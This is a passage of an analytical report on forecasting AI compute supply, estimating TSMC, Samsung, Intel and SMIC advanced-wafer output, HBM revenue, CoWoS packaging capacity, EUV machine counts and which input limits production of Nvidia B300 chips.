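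The prices in that calculation come from a model of 2024 and 2025. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* concluded from the results for the end of 2025 that prices were rising and that TSMC was earning more on each chip. If prices in the third quarter of 2026 were 10% above Epoch AI's, TSMC made 574,000 wafers at 5 nm, slightly fewer than at the end of 2025, and higher prices would account for the whole 10% increase in the table. The 3 nm count would fall to 592,000, which is still 48% growth.

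TSMC's expansion allows a rough test of whether prices rose. According to Tom's Hardware, its combined capacity at 3 nm and 5 nm is growing by an average of 25% a year between 2022 and 2027, which would be 18% over three quarters. The wafer counts in the table grew by 31%. A price rise of about 11% would explain the difference and is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because factories running closer to full capacity would also explain the difference. That possibility is hard to dismiss, since Epoch AI's counts grew by 53% between 2024 and 2025, also much faster than capacity.

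Falling percentages can also mislead. TSMC (2026) put 5 nm at 33% of wafer revenue in the second quarter. That share fell to 28% in the third quarter because 2 nm and 3 nm grew, while revenue from 5 nm stayed at about $11.1 billion. TSMC is also converting some 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is fairly cheap because 3 nm reuses 85 to 90% of the machines. A forecaster should therefore add 5 nm and 3 nm together before looking for a trend in capacity.

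The 2 nm node adds a different difficulty because it is new and has little price history. If TSMC charged $25,000 a wafer, it shipped 126,000 wafers, but if it charged $35,000, it shipped only 90,000. Rounding adds to the error, since a reported 8% can be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, which changes the estimate by about 6% in either direction. Using the exact amounts in TSMC's financial statements removes the rounding error. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 wafers a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026. An output of 105,000 in the third quarter, or 35,000 a month, is consistent with a node that is still ramping up, because a wafer takes months to pass through the factory.

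A model that covers only 3 nm and 5 nm would now miss 12% of TSMC's advanced-logic revenue, but only about 8% of the wafers.

The new node also makes it harder to infer prices from profit margins, as analysts sometimes do. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2 nm chips. Without that explanation, the fall could look like a sign of lower prices.

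Estimates of wafer prices are in US dollars, so TSMC's revenue has to be too. The company keeps its accounts in Taiwan dollars, and its third-quarter revenue was 51% higher than a year earlier in that currency but 41% higher in US dollars.

### Memory

SK hynix said that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron reported its HBM revenue more directly, saying that it was more than $1 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in February 2025, grew nearly 50% in the next quarter, and reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August.

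Epoch AI scales such figures up to the whole market with Counterpoint Research's estimates of each company's share:

world HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's share

If Micron earned $2 billion and had 21% of the market, the market was worth $9.5 billion, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025.

The result depends heavily on which supplier the analyst starts from. If Micron's share was 18%, the same $2 billion implies a market of $11.1 billion, and at 24% it implies $8.3 billion. A three-point error in SK hynix's share, which is about 57%, changes the total by only about 5%. But SK hynix's HBM revenue is an estimate, and if "40%" of DRAM revenue could mean anything from 37% to 43%, that adds an error of about 8%. Micron's revenue figure is more reliable, but dividing by SK hynix's share adds less error, so Epoch AI uses whichever company gives the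 most informative estimate in each quarter.

Counterpoint can't calculate a company's share without first estimating the size of the market. Dividing by that share may therefore do little more than recover Counterpoint's own total, which is why a separate check is valuable. Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarters come close to both years:

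| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn |

The annual check is little help in judging any single quarter, and sales were uneven across quarters. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on selling HBM to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or around a fifth of the quarter's world market. Sales then fell in early 2025. A forecast that extended the 53% growth of late 2024 for one more quarter would have been $11.5 billion, which was too high by $5 billion.

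Counterpoint's market-share figures of about 57% for SK hynix and 21 or 22% each for Samsung and Micron probably describe 2025 better than 2026. Such shares can change quickly. Micron's disclosures, combined with Epoch AI's market totals, imply that its share rose from about 15% to 21% within two quarters. Samsung's share could rise just as fast if it gets its memory into Western accelerators, since Patel and colleagues attribute its large sales to China to its failure to do so. A forecast for 2027 that kept these shares fixed would assume that Samsung doesn't solve this problem by then.

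Estimating how many chips the memory will serve also requires converting dollars to gigabytes. At $12 a gigabyte, the $11.2 billion figure for late 2025 is 930 million gigabytes, and at $15 it is 750 million. Epoch AI uses those two prices for HBM2e, an older generation, so they only illustrate how much the assumed price matters. A supplier that sells the newest and most expensive generation will have a larger share of revenue than of gigabytes, and a general rise in memory prices would look like growth in supply, as a rise in wafer prices does.

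### Packaging

TSMC publishes no figures for CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI collects the estimates that industry analysts make for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. Newer reports from Taiwan put capacity well above what Epoch AI's sources expected for 2026. In wafers per month:

| End of year | Sources used by Epoch AI | Newer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
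| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | just over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 130,000 or more |
| 2027 | | 200,000, perhaps 240,000–260,000 |

Epoch AI's central path rises from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, an increase of 2,250 each month. Capacity is therefore 41,250 in January and 66,000 in December, and the total for the twelve months is 643,500 wafers. Multiplying December's capacity by 12 would give 792,000, which is 23% too high.

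The newer numbers come mostly from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), which relays a DigiTimes report, says TSMC had planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 and ended up above 130,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) also gives 130,000, citing another Taiwanese outlet, TechNews.

Replacing the end-2026 figure changes the total for the whole year. Starting from 70,000 wafers a month, growth to 100,000 gives 1.04 million wafers for 2026, while growth to 130,000 gives 1.23 million. The higher figure adds 19% to the year's output and 28% to the last quarter's. A forecaster still using the older range would probably conclude that packaging limits AI chip production more than it does.

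These reports deserve less confidence for 2027 than for 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so machines TSMC ordered in July 2026 would arrive between February and April 2027. The estimate for the end of 2026 therefore describes equipment TSMC had already bought, whereas TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its orders for 2027 among suppliers. Chen calls the 200,000-wafer figure "market chatter". DigiTimes and TechNews also disagree by about a year on when capacity will reach 260,000, which AsiaAI.FYI puts in 2028.

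The one relevant number TSMC has published is a growth rate. According to Tom's Hardware, it told a conference in 2026 that CoWoS capacity would grow by 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, which is a factor of 18.9 over the five years. A capacity of 200,000 in 2027 would then mean 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the 13,000 to 16,000 that analysts reported for the end of 2023. A capacity of 250,000 would mean 13,200 in 2022, leaving little room for growth during 2023. This favours the lower target only slightly, because 250,000 would also be plausible if growth were 85% a year.

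TSMC's accounts put an upper limit on its revenue from CoWoS packaging. Everything it sold other than wafers brought in NT$196.7 billion (about $6.2 billion) in the second quarter of 2026, and CoWoS is only part of that. Epoch AI estimates that packaging one wafer costs $12,000 for the simpler version of CoWoS and $17,000 for the version that Blackwell uses. The newer estimate of CoWoS output, which grows from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over the year, implies 285,000 wafers in the second quarter, worth $3.4 to $4.8 billion at those prices. That is below the limit, but the older estimate would be too, so the limit is too loose to distinguish between them.

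This check also needs an up-to-date price. TSMC was considering an increase of up to 20% for CoWoS in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but had not confirmed it. The capacity estimates do not depend on prices, which is an advantage over the method for wafers.

All these figures are for TSMC, but other companies package AI chips too. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms working with TSMC are adding capacity, and that Intel sells a competing process called EMIB. If TSMC has 90% of advanced packaging, as TrendForce estimates, its 130,000 wafers a month would correspond to about 144,000 worldwide. Before making that adjustment, a forecaster should find out whether the 130,000 already includes work that TSMC sends to its partners, because if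 it does, the adjustment may count the same machines twice.

### Samsung and Intel

The method that works for TSMC fails for its competitors because they don't publish revenue by node. Intel's foundry division reported $17.8 billion of revenue in 2025, but only $307 million came from outside customers, mostly for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. The rest is what Intel charged other parts of the company, so it doesn't reflect market prices. Intel also doesn't report wafer and packaging revenue separately.

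Tom's Hardware estimates that processes using EUV lithography, which roughly correspond to advanced logic, account for between 10 and 20% of Intel's wafer revenue. Taking 20% of the division's whole revenue gives an upper limit of $3.6 billion for the year, which would pay for about 204,000 wafers at TSMC's 5 nm price, or 17,000 a month. Intel could soon make many more, because one of its newest factories, Fab 52 in Arizona, will have a capacity of about 40,000 wafers a month when complete.

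Samsung sells more to outsiders, but it doesn't publish a breakdown like TSMC's. TrendForce's estimate that Samsung has 5.9% of the market implies foundry revenue of about $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but we can only guess how much of that came from 5 nm or newer nodes. Assuming TSMC's 5 nm price, Samsung made about 16,000 advanced wafers a month if those nodes brought in a quarter of the revenue, and about 50,000 if they brought in four-fifths.

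These rough numbers can be used to test the 90% figure. Epoch AI's method gives TSMC about 391,000 wafers a month in the same quarter, with 2 nm wafers priced at the illustrative $30,000. With Intel at 17,000 and Samsung between 16,000 and 50,000, TSMC's share is between 85 and 92%. Epoch AI's range of 85 to 95% therefore looks reasonable, though its upper end looks a little high. Samsung probably charges less than TSMC for a comparable wafer, because it has so few customers. If so, Samsung made more wafers than estimated here, and TSMC's share is lower.

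### SMIC

SMIC's output is the hardest to estimate because the company works under American export controls and has good reason to say little about its most advanced lines. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. Most of that capacity is 7 nm-class, so it falls outside a market defined as 5 nm and below. An analyst who includes it must also include TSMC's 7 nm output, which was about 130,000 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, assuming an illustrative price of $10,000 a wafer.

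SMIC publishes its total revenue, which limits how much it could have earned from advanced wafers. TrendForce's 5.4% share amounts to about $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Patel and colleagues' path implies capacity for roughly 50,000 advanced wafers a month then, or 150,000 in the quarter. If SMIC used all of that capacity and charged $10,000 a wafer, it would have earned $1.5 billion from advanced wafers, half its revenue. That share seems high because SMIC has a large business in older chips. It may have left part of the capacity idle, charged less, or built less than estimated, and only its revenue by node could settle which.

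Analysts can also take apart finished products. A laboratory opens a chip, examines its layers under a microscope and measures the die, which is usually enough to identify the foundry and the node. This is strong evidence that SMIC can make a given chip, but working out how many it has made also requires an estimate of sales.

Estimating a foundry's output from chip sales can go badly wrong, as Huawei's Ascend accelerators show. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Because the 910C model contains two dies, those chips needed about 2 million dies. But Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. In principle, the TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend sold in both years, so the sales figures put no lower limit on SMIC's output. Teardowns of many chips bought at different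 times could show when SMIC's dies began to replace TSMC's.

Even with a reliable count of dies, analysts do not know the yield. If half of SMIC's large dies fail, making a given number of good ones takes twice as many wafers as it would with perfect yield. Analysts who estimate computing power from wafers have the same difficulty. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats die yield and SMIC's wafer capacity as the two main inputs to its estimate of what China can produce.

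The remaining method is to count the machines SMIC buys. Foreign suppliers publish their sales to China, and an advanced line needs a known set of equipment for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity. Purchases also come before production, so this is the only one of the three methods that is much use for estimating capacity a year or two ahead.

The weakness of estimating output from equipment sales is that a sale doesn't show how the buyer will use the machine. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to order years' worth of equipment before new controls took effect, so some of it may be in storage. Some of it makes older chips. ASML can still sell its NXT:1980 lithography machine to certain SMIC sites, and the machine is capable of 7 nm-class work but just as useful for mature nodes. Some equipment also goes to companies other than SMIC. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking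 equipment in 2024, after spending almost nothing two years earlier, and Patel and colleagues believe that factories it secretly controls could outproduce SMIC in 2026. An estimate based on China's imports would include those factories, but one based on SMIC's accounts would not.

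## Estimating equipment makers' shares and the capacity they allow

Every foundry and memory maker buys its tools from the same few companies, including ASML. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of the tools for deposition and etching. KLA, also American, leads in inspection, which finds defects and measures features during production.

Losing an equipment maker would reduce output more slowly than losing a foundry. TSMC's wafer production would end at once if the company stopped operating, but machines ASML had already sold would keep printing without it. The industry would first lose its ability to expand, and output would fall later, as parts and servicing ran out. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many machines are already working as well as each company's share of sales.

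### Shares of the whole market

Analysts usually estimate an equipment maker's market share by dividing its sales by a market total from SEMI, the industry association for chipmaking equipment and materials. In April, SEMI (2026) put worldwide equipment sales in 2025 at $135.1 billion, using figures from its own members and those of its Japanese counterpart. Wafer fabrication equipment accounted for $116.9 billion, according to SEMI's mid-year forecast (2026). Most of the rest was for testing and packaging.

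ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, including €24.5 billion for systems and €8.2 billion for servicing and upgrades. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives €11.6 billion for EUV systems alone. At $1.13 to the euro, roughly the average for 2025, those figures produce several different shares:

| ASML sales counted | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including servicing | Wafer fabrication equipment | 32% |
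| All systems | Wafer fabrication equipment | 24% |
| All systems | All chipmaking equipment | 20% |
| EUV systems | Wafer fabrication equipment | 11% |
| EUV systems | EUV systems | 100% |

The 24% is the best figure for ASML's share of the whole market. SEMI's definition of wafer fabrication equipment lists kinds of machines and doesn't mention servicing, so including ASML's service revenue would probably count money that the market total leaves out.

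The other companies' accounts need more adjustment because their financial years don't match the calendar year. These are rounded figures for the financial years that ended in 2025:

| Company | Year ended | Sales | Share of $116.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (chipmaking systems) | October | $20.8 billion | 18% |
| Tokyo Electron (including servicing) | March | $16 billion | 14% |
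| Lam Research (systems) | June | $11.5 billion | 10% |
| KLA (products, without servicing) | June | $9.5 billion | 8% |

Tokyo Electron's estimated share is too high because it includes servicing. Lam's is probably too low, since its sales were growing and half of its financial year fell in 2024. Including ASML's 24%, the five companies have about three-quarters of the market.

SEMI's total may also be missing some sales. Toolmakers that belong to neither association don't have to submit figures, and some Chinese companies may be among them. If those companies sold $5 billion of equipment that SEMI didn't count, ASML's world share would be about 23% instead of 24%. The same omission would have a much larger effect on a share of the Chinese market.

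The market is growing fast enough to make annual figures out of date. SEMI (2026) reported in December that sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) gives $40.53 billion for the second quarter, up 11% from the first, so sales for the first three quarters came to about $126 billion. In July, SEMI forecast $165.9 billion for the whole year. That would require fourth-quarter sales to fall to about $40 billion, 18% below the third quarter. The forecast is probably too low, as was the one from a year earlier, which put sales at $125.5 billion for 2025 and $138.1 billion for 2026.

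### Shares of a single step

ASML's 24% share is a poor measure of how much the industry depends on it. Its lithography systems brought in about $26.7 billion. If Nikon and Canon, the other established makers, together sold $3 billion of chipmaking lithography systems (an illustrative figure), ASML had about 90% of the lithography market. Only ASML sells EUV systems, yet they made up just 11% of spending on wafer fabrication equipment.

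Nothing sold by the other four companies can replace an EUV machine. An etch tool removes material where a pattern already exists, so a factory without lithography can't make a chip, however many etch tools it has. Akimitsu argues that analysts should therefore define a market around a single production step, where the customer has nothing else to buy. Squaring and adding the five companies' shares of the whole equipment market gives an HHI of about 1,260, compared with 10,000 for EUV.

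Shares of the whole equipment market also understate concentration at other steps. A coater/developer spreads light-sensitive resist over a wafer before lithography and develops the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron says it supplies nearly all the coater/developers connected to EUV machines. Its 14% share of the whole market doesn't reflect that position, just as ASML's 24% doesn't reflect its position in EUV. KLA has 8% of the whole market but sells more than half of all inspection and measurement equipment. Etch and deposition have more competition, because Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron all sell both kinds of tool, but a chipmaker may still depend on one company for a particular film or a very deep etch.

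SEMI tracks more than 22 market segments, but it sells the detailed data by subscription. Analysts without a subscription add up revenue from the product lines in company accounts, but these lines often combine several manufacturing steps. Applied Materials, for example, reports one revenue figure for systems that deposit, etch, polish and inspect. A published share for "etch" or "deposition" therefore usually includes an analyst's guess about how to divide that figure.

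Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of machines. ASML's EUV system sales rose 39% in 2025, but the number of machines sold rose only 9%, from 44 to 48. Customers bought more expensive models, including four of the new High-NA type, which can print finer patterns. The newer standard machines are also faster, so capacity grew by more than 9%, but almost certainly by less than 39%.

### Machines already in factories

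The installed base is the number of machines in use. It grows with each year's sales and shrinks as owners retire machines or can't repair them. In 2025, ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading these machines, which was a quarter of its revenue and 26% more than the year before. ASML attributes much of the strength of this revenue to servicing a growing number of EUV machines.

Upgrades can add capacity that shipment counts leave out. In 2025, ASML carried out so many upgrades on its latest standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, that a substantial part of its EUV revenue moved from system sales to servicing. An upgrade that made 100 machines 10% faster would add as much capacity as ten new machines.

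There is little public evidence on how long tools can run without their makers, and two Chinese memory companies had opposite experiences. In 2018 the American government cut Fujian Jinhua off from American suppliers, who withdrew their staff while it was still setting up its first factory. Its plans for mass production collapsed within months. American toolmakers also withdrew engineers from YMTC, a maker of flash memory, in October 2022, but YMTC kept producing and later released more advanced chips.

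The difference is probably because YMTC already had working lines and trained staff. It could also still get tools and help from Japanese and Chinese suppliers, so its experience doesn't show how long a factory would last if every foreign supplier left. Neither company used EUV machines, which would probably fail sooner than etch tools. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and this gradually dirties a mirror that only ASML's supply chain can replace.

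Because nobody knows the failure rate, a forecaster should try several. ASML had sold roughly 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. ASML (2026) has capacity to make around 65 standard ones in 2026, plans to add 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. If each 30% refers to the 2026 figure, that means about 85 machines in 2027 and 104 in 2028. The table compares those plans with a complete halt to sales and support at the end of 2026:

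| EUV machines working | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML follows its plans | 365 | 450 | 554 |
| ASML stops, no machines fail | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| ASML stops, 10% fail each year | 365 | 329 | 296 |
| ASML stops, 30% fail each year | 365 | 256 | 179 |

Even if every EUV machine kept working, the industry would have 34% fewer than planned after two years. If 10% failed each year, it would have 47% fewer, and if 30% failed each year, 68% fewer. A forecast that multiplied compute by the share of EUV machines not made by ASML would give zero compute in all three cases.

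The lost expansion would also take time to affect chip sales. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives. A halt at the end of 2026 would have little effect on expansion during 2027, because the machines for that year's new lines would mostly have been delivered. Failures of existing machines, however, would reduce wafer output immediately.

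### From EUV machines to wafers

Forecasters can turn machine sales into an estimate of new wafer capacity:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × productive hours per month ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

The last term is needed because a wafer goes through the EUV machine once for each layer printed with EUV. If each wafer needs 20 exposures, a machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour finishes the EUV work on only ten wafers an hour.

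ASML recorded sales of 44 standard EUV machines in 2025, some of them to memory makers. Logic customers accounted for €16.1 billion of the €24.5 billion in system sales, or 66%, and applying that percentage to EUV gives 29 machines for logic. This is a guess, because ASML's accounts don't break down EUV machines by use. The company rates the NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour.

The other two inputs are also guesses. Machines stop for maintenance, wait for wafers and run test batches, so suppose they expose wafers at the rated speed for 60% of the year, or 438 hours a month. A 3 nm-class wafer might need 20 EUV exposures. The result is

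29 × 220 × 438 ÷ 20 ≈ 140,000 wafers per month.

Changing the two guesses gives:

| EUV exposures per wafer | 40% productive | 60% productive | 80% productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 186,000 | 279,000 | 373,000 |
| 15 | 124,000 | 186,000 | 248,000 |
| 20 | 93,000 | 140,000 | 186,000 |
| 25 | 75,000 | 112,000 | 149,000 |
| 30 | 62,000 | 93,000 | 124,000 |

Cutting the number of EUV exposures per wafer from 20 to 15 raises capacity by a third, while increasing it from 20 to 30 lowers capacity by a third. Foundries don't publish their exposure counts, which also change between versions of a node. A foundry can sometimes use fewer EUV exposures by simplifying a layer or printing it with older machines.

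Applying the same assumptions to every EUV machine in use shows that the assumptions are too optimistic. If two-thirds of the 300 machines sold by the end of 2025 were making logic, those 200 machines could have produced about 960,000 wafers a month. That is 2.7 times the roughly 361,000 wafers a month that Epoch AI's method gives for actual world output at 3 nm and 5 nm in late 2025.

Several things could explain the gap. Many of the 300 machines are older and slower than the NXE:3800E, and some do research or were still being installed. The rated speed also assumes a fairly low dose of light. Difficult layers need a higher dose, so each exposure takes longer.

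A simpler method avoids these problems by dividing actual monthly output by the number of machines installed: 361,000 ÷ 200, or about 1,800 wafers a month for each machine. The 29 machines sold for logic in 2025 would then add 52,000 wafers a month. This method doesn't require estimates of productive hours or exposures, as long as future wafers need about as many exposures as today's. The per-machine figure is probably too low for new machines, because they are faster than the average installed one.

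The two methods suggest that one year of EUV sales can expand advanced logic capacity by between 14% and 39%. TSMC's planned growth of 25% a year at 3 nm and 5 nm falls within this range. Forecasters can treat the lower estimate as the growth the industry would achieve if each new machine produced no more than an old one, and the higher estimate as a limit it is unlikely to reach.

This limit may soon matter, because ASML expects its planned supply of machines to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). But AI chips use only a small part of the world's advanced logic capacity, so their designers could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers.

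### Printing advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV, so the EUV monopoly isn't a hard ceiling on production. It uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm. These machines can't print the closest lines in one exposure, so SMIC divides the pattern between several masks and exposes and etches the wafer for each one, a process called multiple patterning. Patel and colleagues think ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine, could probably go beyond 7 nm if the buyer could ignore the cost or get a subsidy for it.

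Using DUV machines in place of EUV takes more machine time. If one EUV layer takes four DUV exposures, a DUV machine running at 275 wafers an hour finishes about 69 wafers an hour for that layer, compared with 220 for the EUV machine. The factory also needs more etch and deposition tools for the steps between exposures.

Replacing EUV exposures with a larger number of DUV exposures also lowers yield. Suppose a process replaces 20 EUV exposures with 60 DUV exposures. If each of the 40 extra exposures ruins 0.5% of the dies, about 82% of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive. If each ruins 1%, only 67% survive. These rates are illustrative. SMIC doesn't publish its real ones, but Patel and colleagues describe its 7 nm-class yields as poor.

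DUV chips also have a lower transistor density. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, and 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next GPU will use. With the 82% survival rate, a SMIC wafer would supply about 41% as many working transistors as a TSMC wafer if yields are otherwise equal. Epoch AI expects SMIC's density to stay at or below that of a 5 nm-class process until at least the end of the decade.

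China can make some advanced chips without EUV, but a forecaster who counts SMIC's wafers as equal to TSMC's would overstate China's compute by more than a factor of two. Using DUV instead also does little to reduce dependence on ASML, which makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines, the kind used for this work. Nikon is the only other established seller.

### Buying ahead of controls

Chinese chipmakers could rush their equipment orders because governments usually signal new export controls well before they take effect. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American rules six months late or not at all. During these gaps, Japanese toolmakers could sell equipment that American companies could not, and charge more for rushed orders. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to restrict it, but the restriction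 never came.

Total sales are consistent with early buying. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, almost as much as in 2024 and more than a third of the world total. It also accounted for 42% of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to heise online. ASML expected China's share of its total sales to fall to about 20% in 2026.

A fall after a surge could mean that customers had bought machines early. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, rejected this explanation, saying that the machines ASML ships "are actually in a chips factory" (Parameter, *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*). ASML's engineers install its machines, so Dassen was in a position to know. His statement doesn't cover other companies' tools, which can be easier to store, and a machine can be in a factory long before the factory needs it.

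Stockpiling costs money even when the tools work perfectly. At an 8% cost of capital, buying $10 billion of equipment two years early costs about $1.7 billion. The buyer also has to guess which tools it will need, and stored tools lack the maker's later improvements. A factory that has to install them without the maker's engineers will probably take longer to reach a good yield, although the stored tools don't lower yield directly.

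A stockpile raises capacity for a while and then runs out. If a chipmaker has stockpiled two years' worth of its normal equipment purchases, and the parts as well, a forecaster should delay a ban's effect on its expansion by about two years. This doesn't apply to EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China.

### Chinese toolmakers and a Chinese EUV machine

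Chinese companies can already replace some foreign tools. Naura and AMEC sell etch and deposition equipment to Chinese chipmakers, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools to equip factories and to take apart and copy. Chinese toolmakers have made slower progress in lithography and inspection.

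Replacing a foreign tool is expensive even when a Chinese version exists. The chipmaker has to run test wafers and adjust the steps before and after it, and yield often suffers until that work is done. If the Chinese tool is less reliable, working 80% of the time instead of 90%, the factory needs 12.5% more of them for the same output. A forecaster should also consider which tool is hardest to replace, because a factory with Chinese tools for nine steps out of ten still can't run without a tool for the tenth.

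That step is EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI also expects that China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

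ASML's history supports the later date. It delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019. Chinese engineers may need less than 13 years because they know the method works and have ASML's machines to copy. They still have to make the light source powerful enough, the mirrors accurate enough and the whole machine reliable enough to run all day.

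The first Chinese machines would also add little capacity. Suppose China had ten that exposed 50 wafers an hour and were productive 40% of the time. At 20 exposures per wafer, they could support about 7,300 wafers a month, compared with the 60,000 that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to be able to make at 7 nm and below by the end of 2026. The chips on those wafers could be denser than any SMIC makes with DUV, but China would need dozens of machines, or much faster ones, to change a forecast of its total compute much.

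## Turning component supply into training compute

A forecaster who has estimated the supply of wafers, memory and packaging still has to work out how many finished chips those parts will make, convert the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), add each year's new H100e to the stock already running, and estimate what fraction of that stock goes into a training run. The first two steps are mostly arithmetic. The last step depends on decisions inside a few companies and adds most of the uncertainty.

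### From parts to finished chips

Each input sets its own limit on production. For a chip with *k* processor dies and *g* gigabytes of memory, the limits are:

- logic: wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ *k*
- packaging: packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- memory: gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ *g*

The industry can finish no more chips than the smallest of the three numbers. Epoch AI uses the same relations in reverse to work out how much of each input a known number of chips consumed.

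Nvidia's B300 has two dies and 288 gigabytes of memory. Epoch AI excludes the outer 3 mm of each wafer, which leaves room for about 64 dies of nearly the maximum size. It puts die yields at advanced nodes between 50 and 85%, with large dies at the lower end, so 65% is a reasonable guess. To estimate packages per wafer, Epoch AI lays out the dies and the 11 by 11 mm memory stacks to size the interposer, then counts how many interposers fit on a wafer. The B300's interposer is roughly 52 by 55 mm, so about 16 fit. The simpler version of CoWoS packaging yields 95 to 99%, and Epoch AI assumes somewhat less for the version Blackwell needs. The calculation here uses 90%.

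One logic wafer is then enough for 64 × 0.65 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 18.7 finished B300s, and one packaging wafer is enough for 14.4. Each finished chip contains 288 gigabytes of memory but uses up an average of 320, because a failed package usually ruins the memory in it. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory costs $4,800 per finished chip.

As a rough check, these guesses plus $600 for minor components imply a production cost of about $5,900 for a B200, the earlier Blackwell with 192 gigabytes of memory. That falls within Epoch AI's estimate of $5,700 to $7,300.

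Applying them to Epoch AI's supply estimates for the fourth quarter of 2025 gives:

| Input | World supply in the quarter | B300s it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class logic | 640,000 wafers | 12.0 million |
| CoWoS packaging | 191,000 wafers | 2.75 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 2.33 million |

If the world had made only B300s that quarter, memory would have limited output to 2.33 million chips. This estimate is sensitive to the memory price. At $12 a gigabyte, the same $11.2 billion would have bought enough memory for 2.9 million chips, and packaging would have been the limit instead.

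Packaging yield appears in all three formulas, so an error in it changes the estimated number of chips but not which input is binding. Die yield appears only in the first formula, whose input was not binding in late 2025. If TSMC had raised die yield from 65% to 75% then, the number of B300s that could be finished would not have increased.

### How the binding input moved

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 10% of its advanced logic. Nvidia alone consumed 69% of the HBM, up from 46% in 2024.

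These figures come from Epoch AI's quarterly dataset, while the 12% for logic quoted earlier comes from a shorter analysis of the same year by Epoch AI. The two versions count nearly the same number of logic wafers used by AI, around 380,000 to 400,000, and the difference is mostly in the total. The shorter analysis assumes that a chip's logic dates from 16 weeks before sale, so it compares 2025's chips with the smaller wafer supply of September 2024 to August 2025. The quarterly version uses ten weeks and is the better one for following changes within the year:

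| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the binding input in late 2024 and early 2025, but memory had replaced it by the end of 2025. TSMC expanded packaging quickly, and the switch from H100s to B300s nearly doubled the memory required for each packaging wafer. By the same layout method, about 30 H100s with 80 gigabytes each fit on a wafer, so a full wafer of them needs 2,400 gigabytes of memory. A full wafer of B300s needs 4,600 gigabytes.

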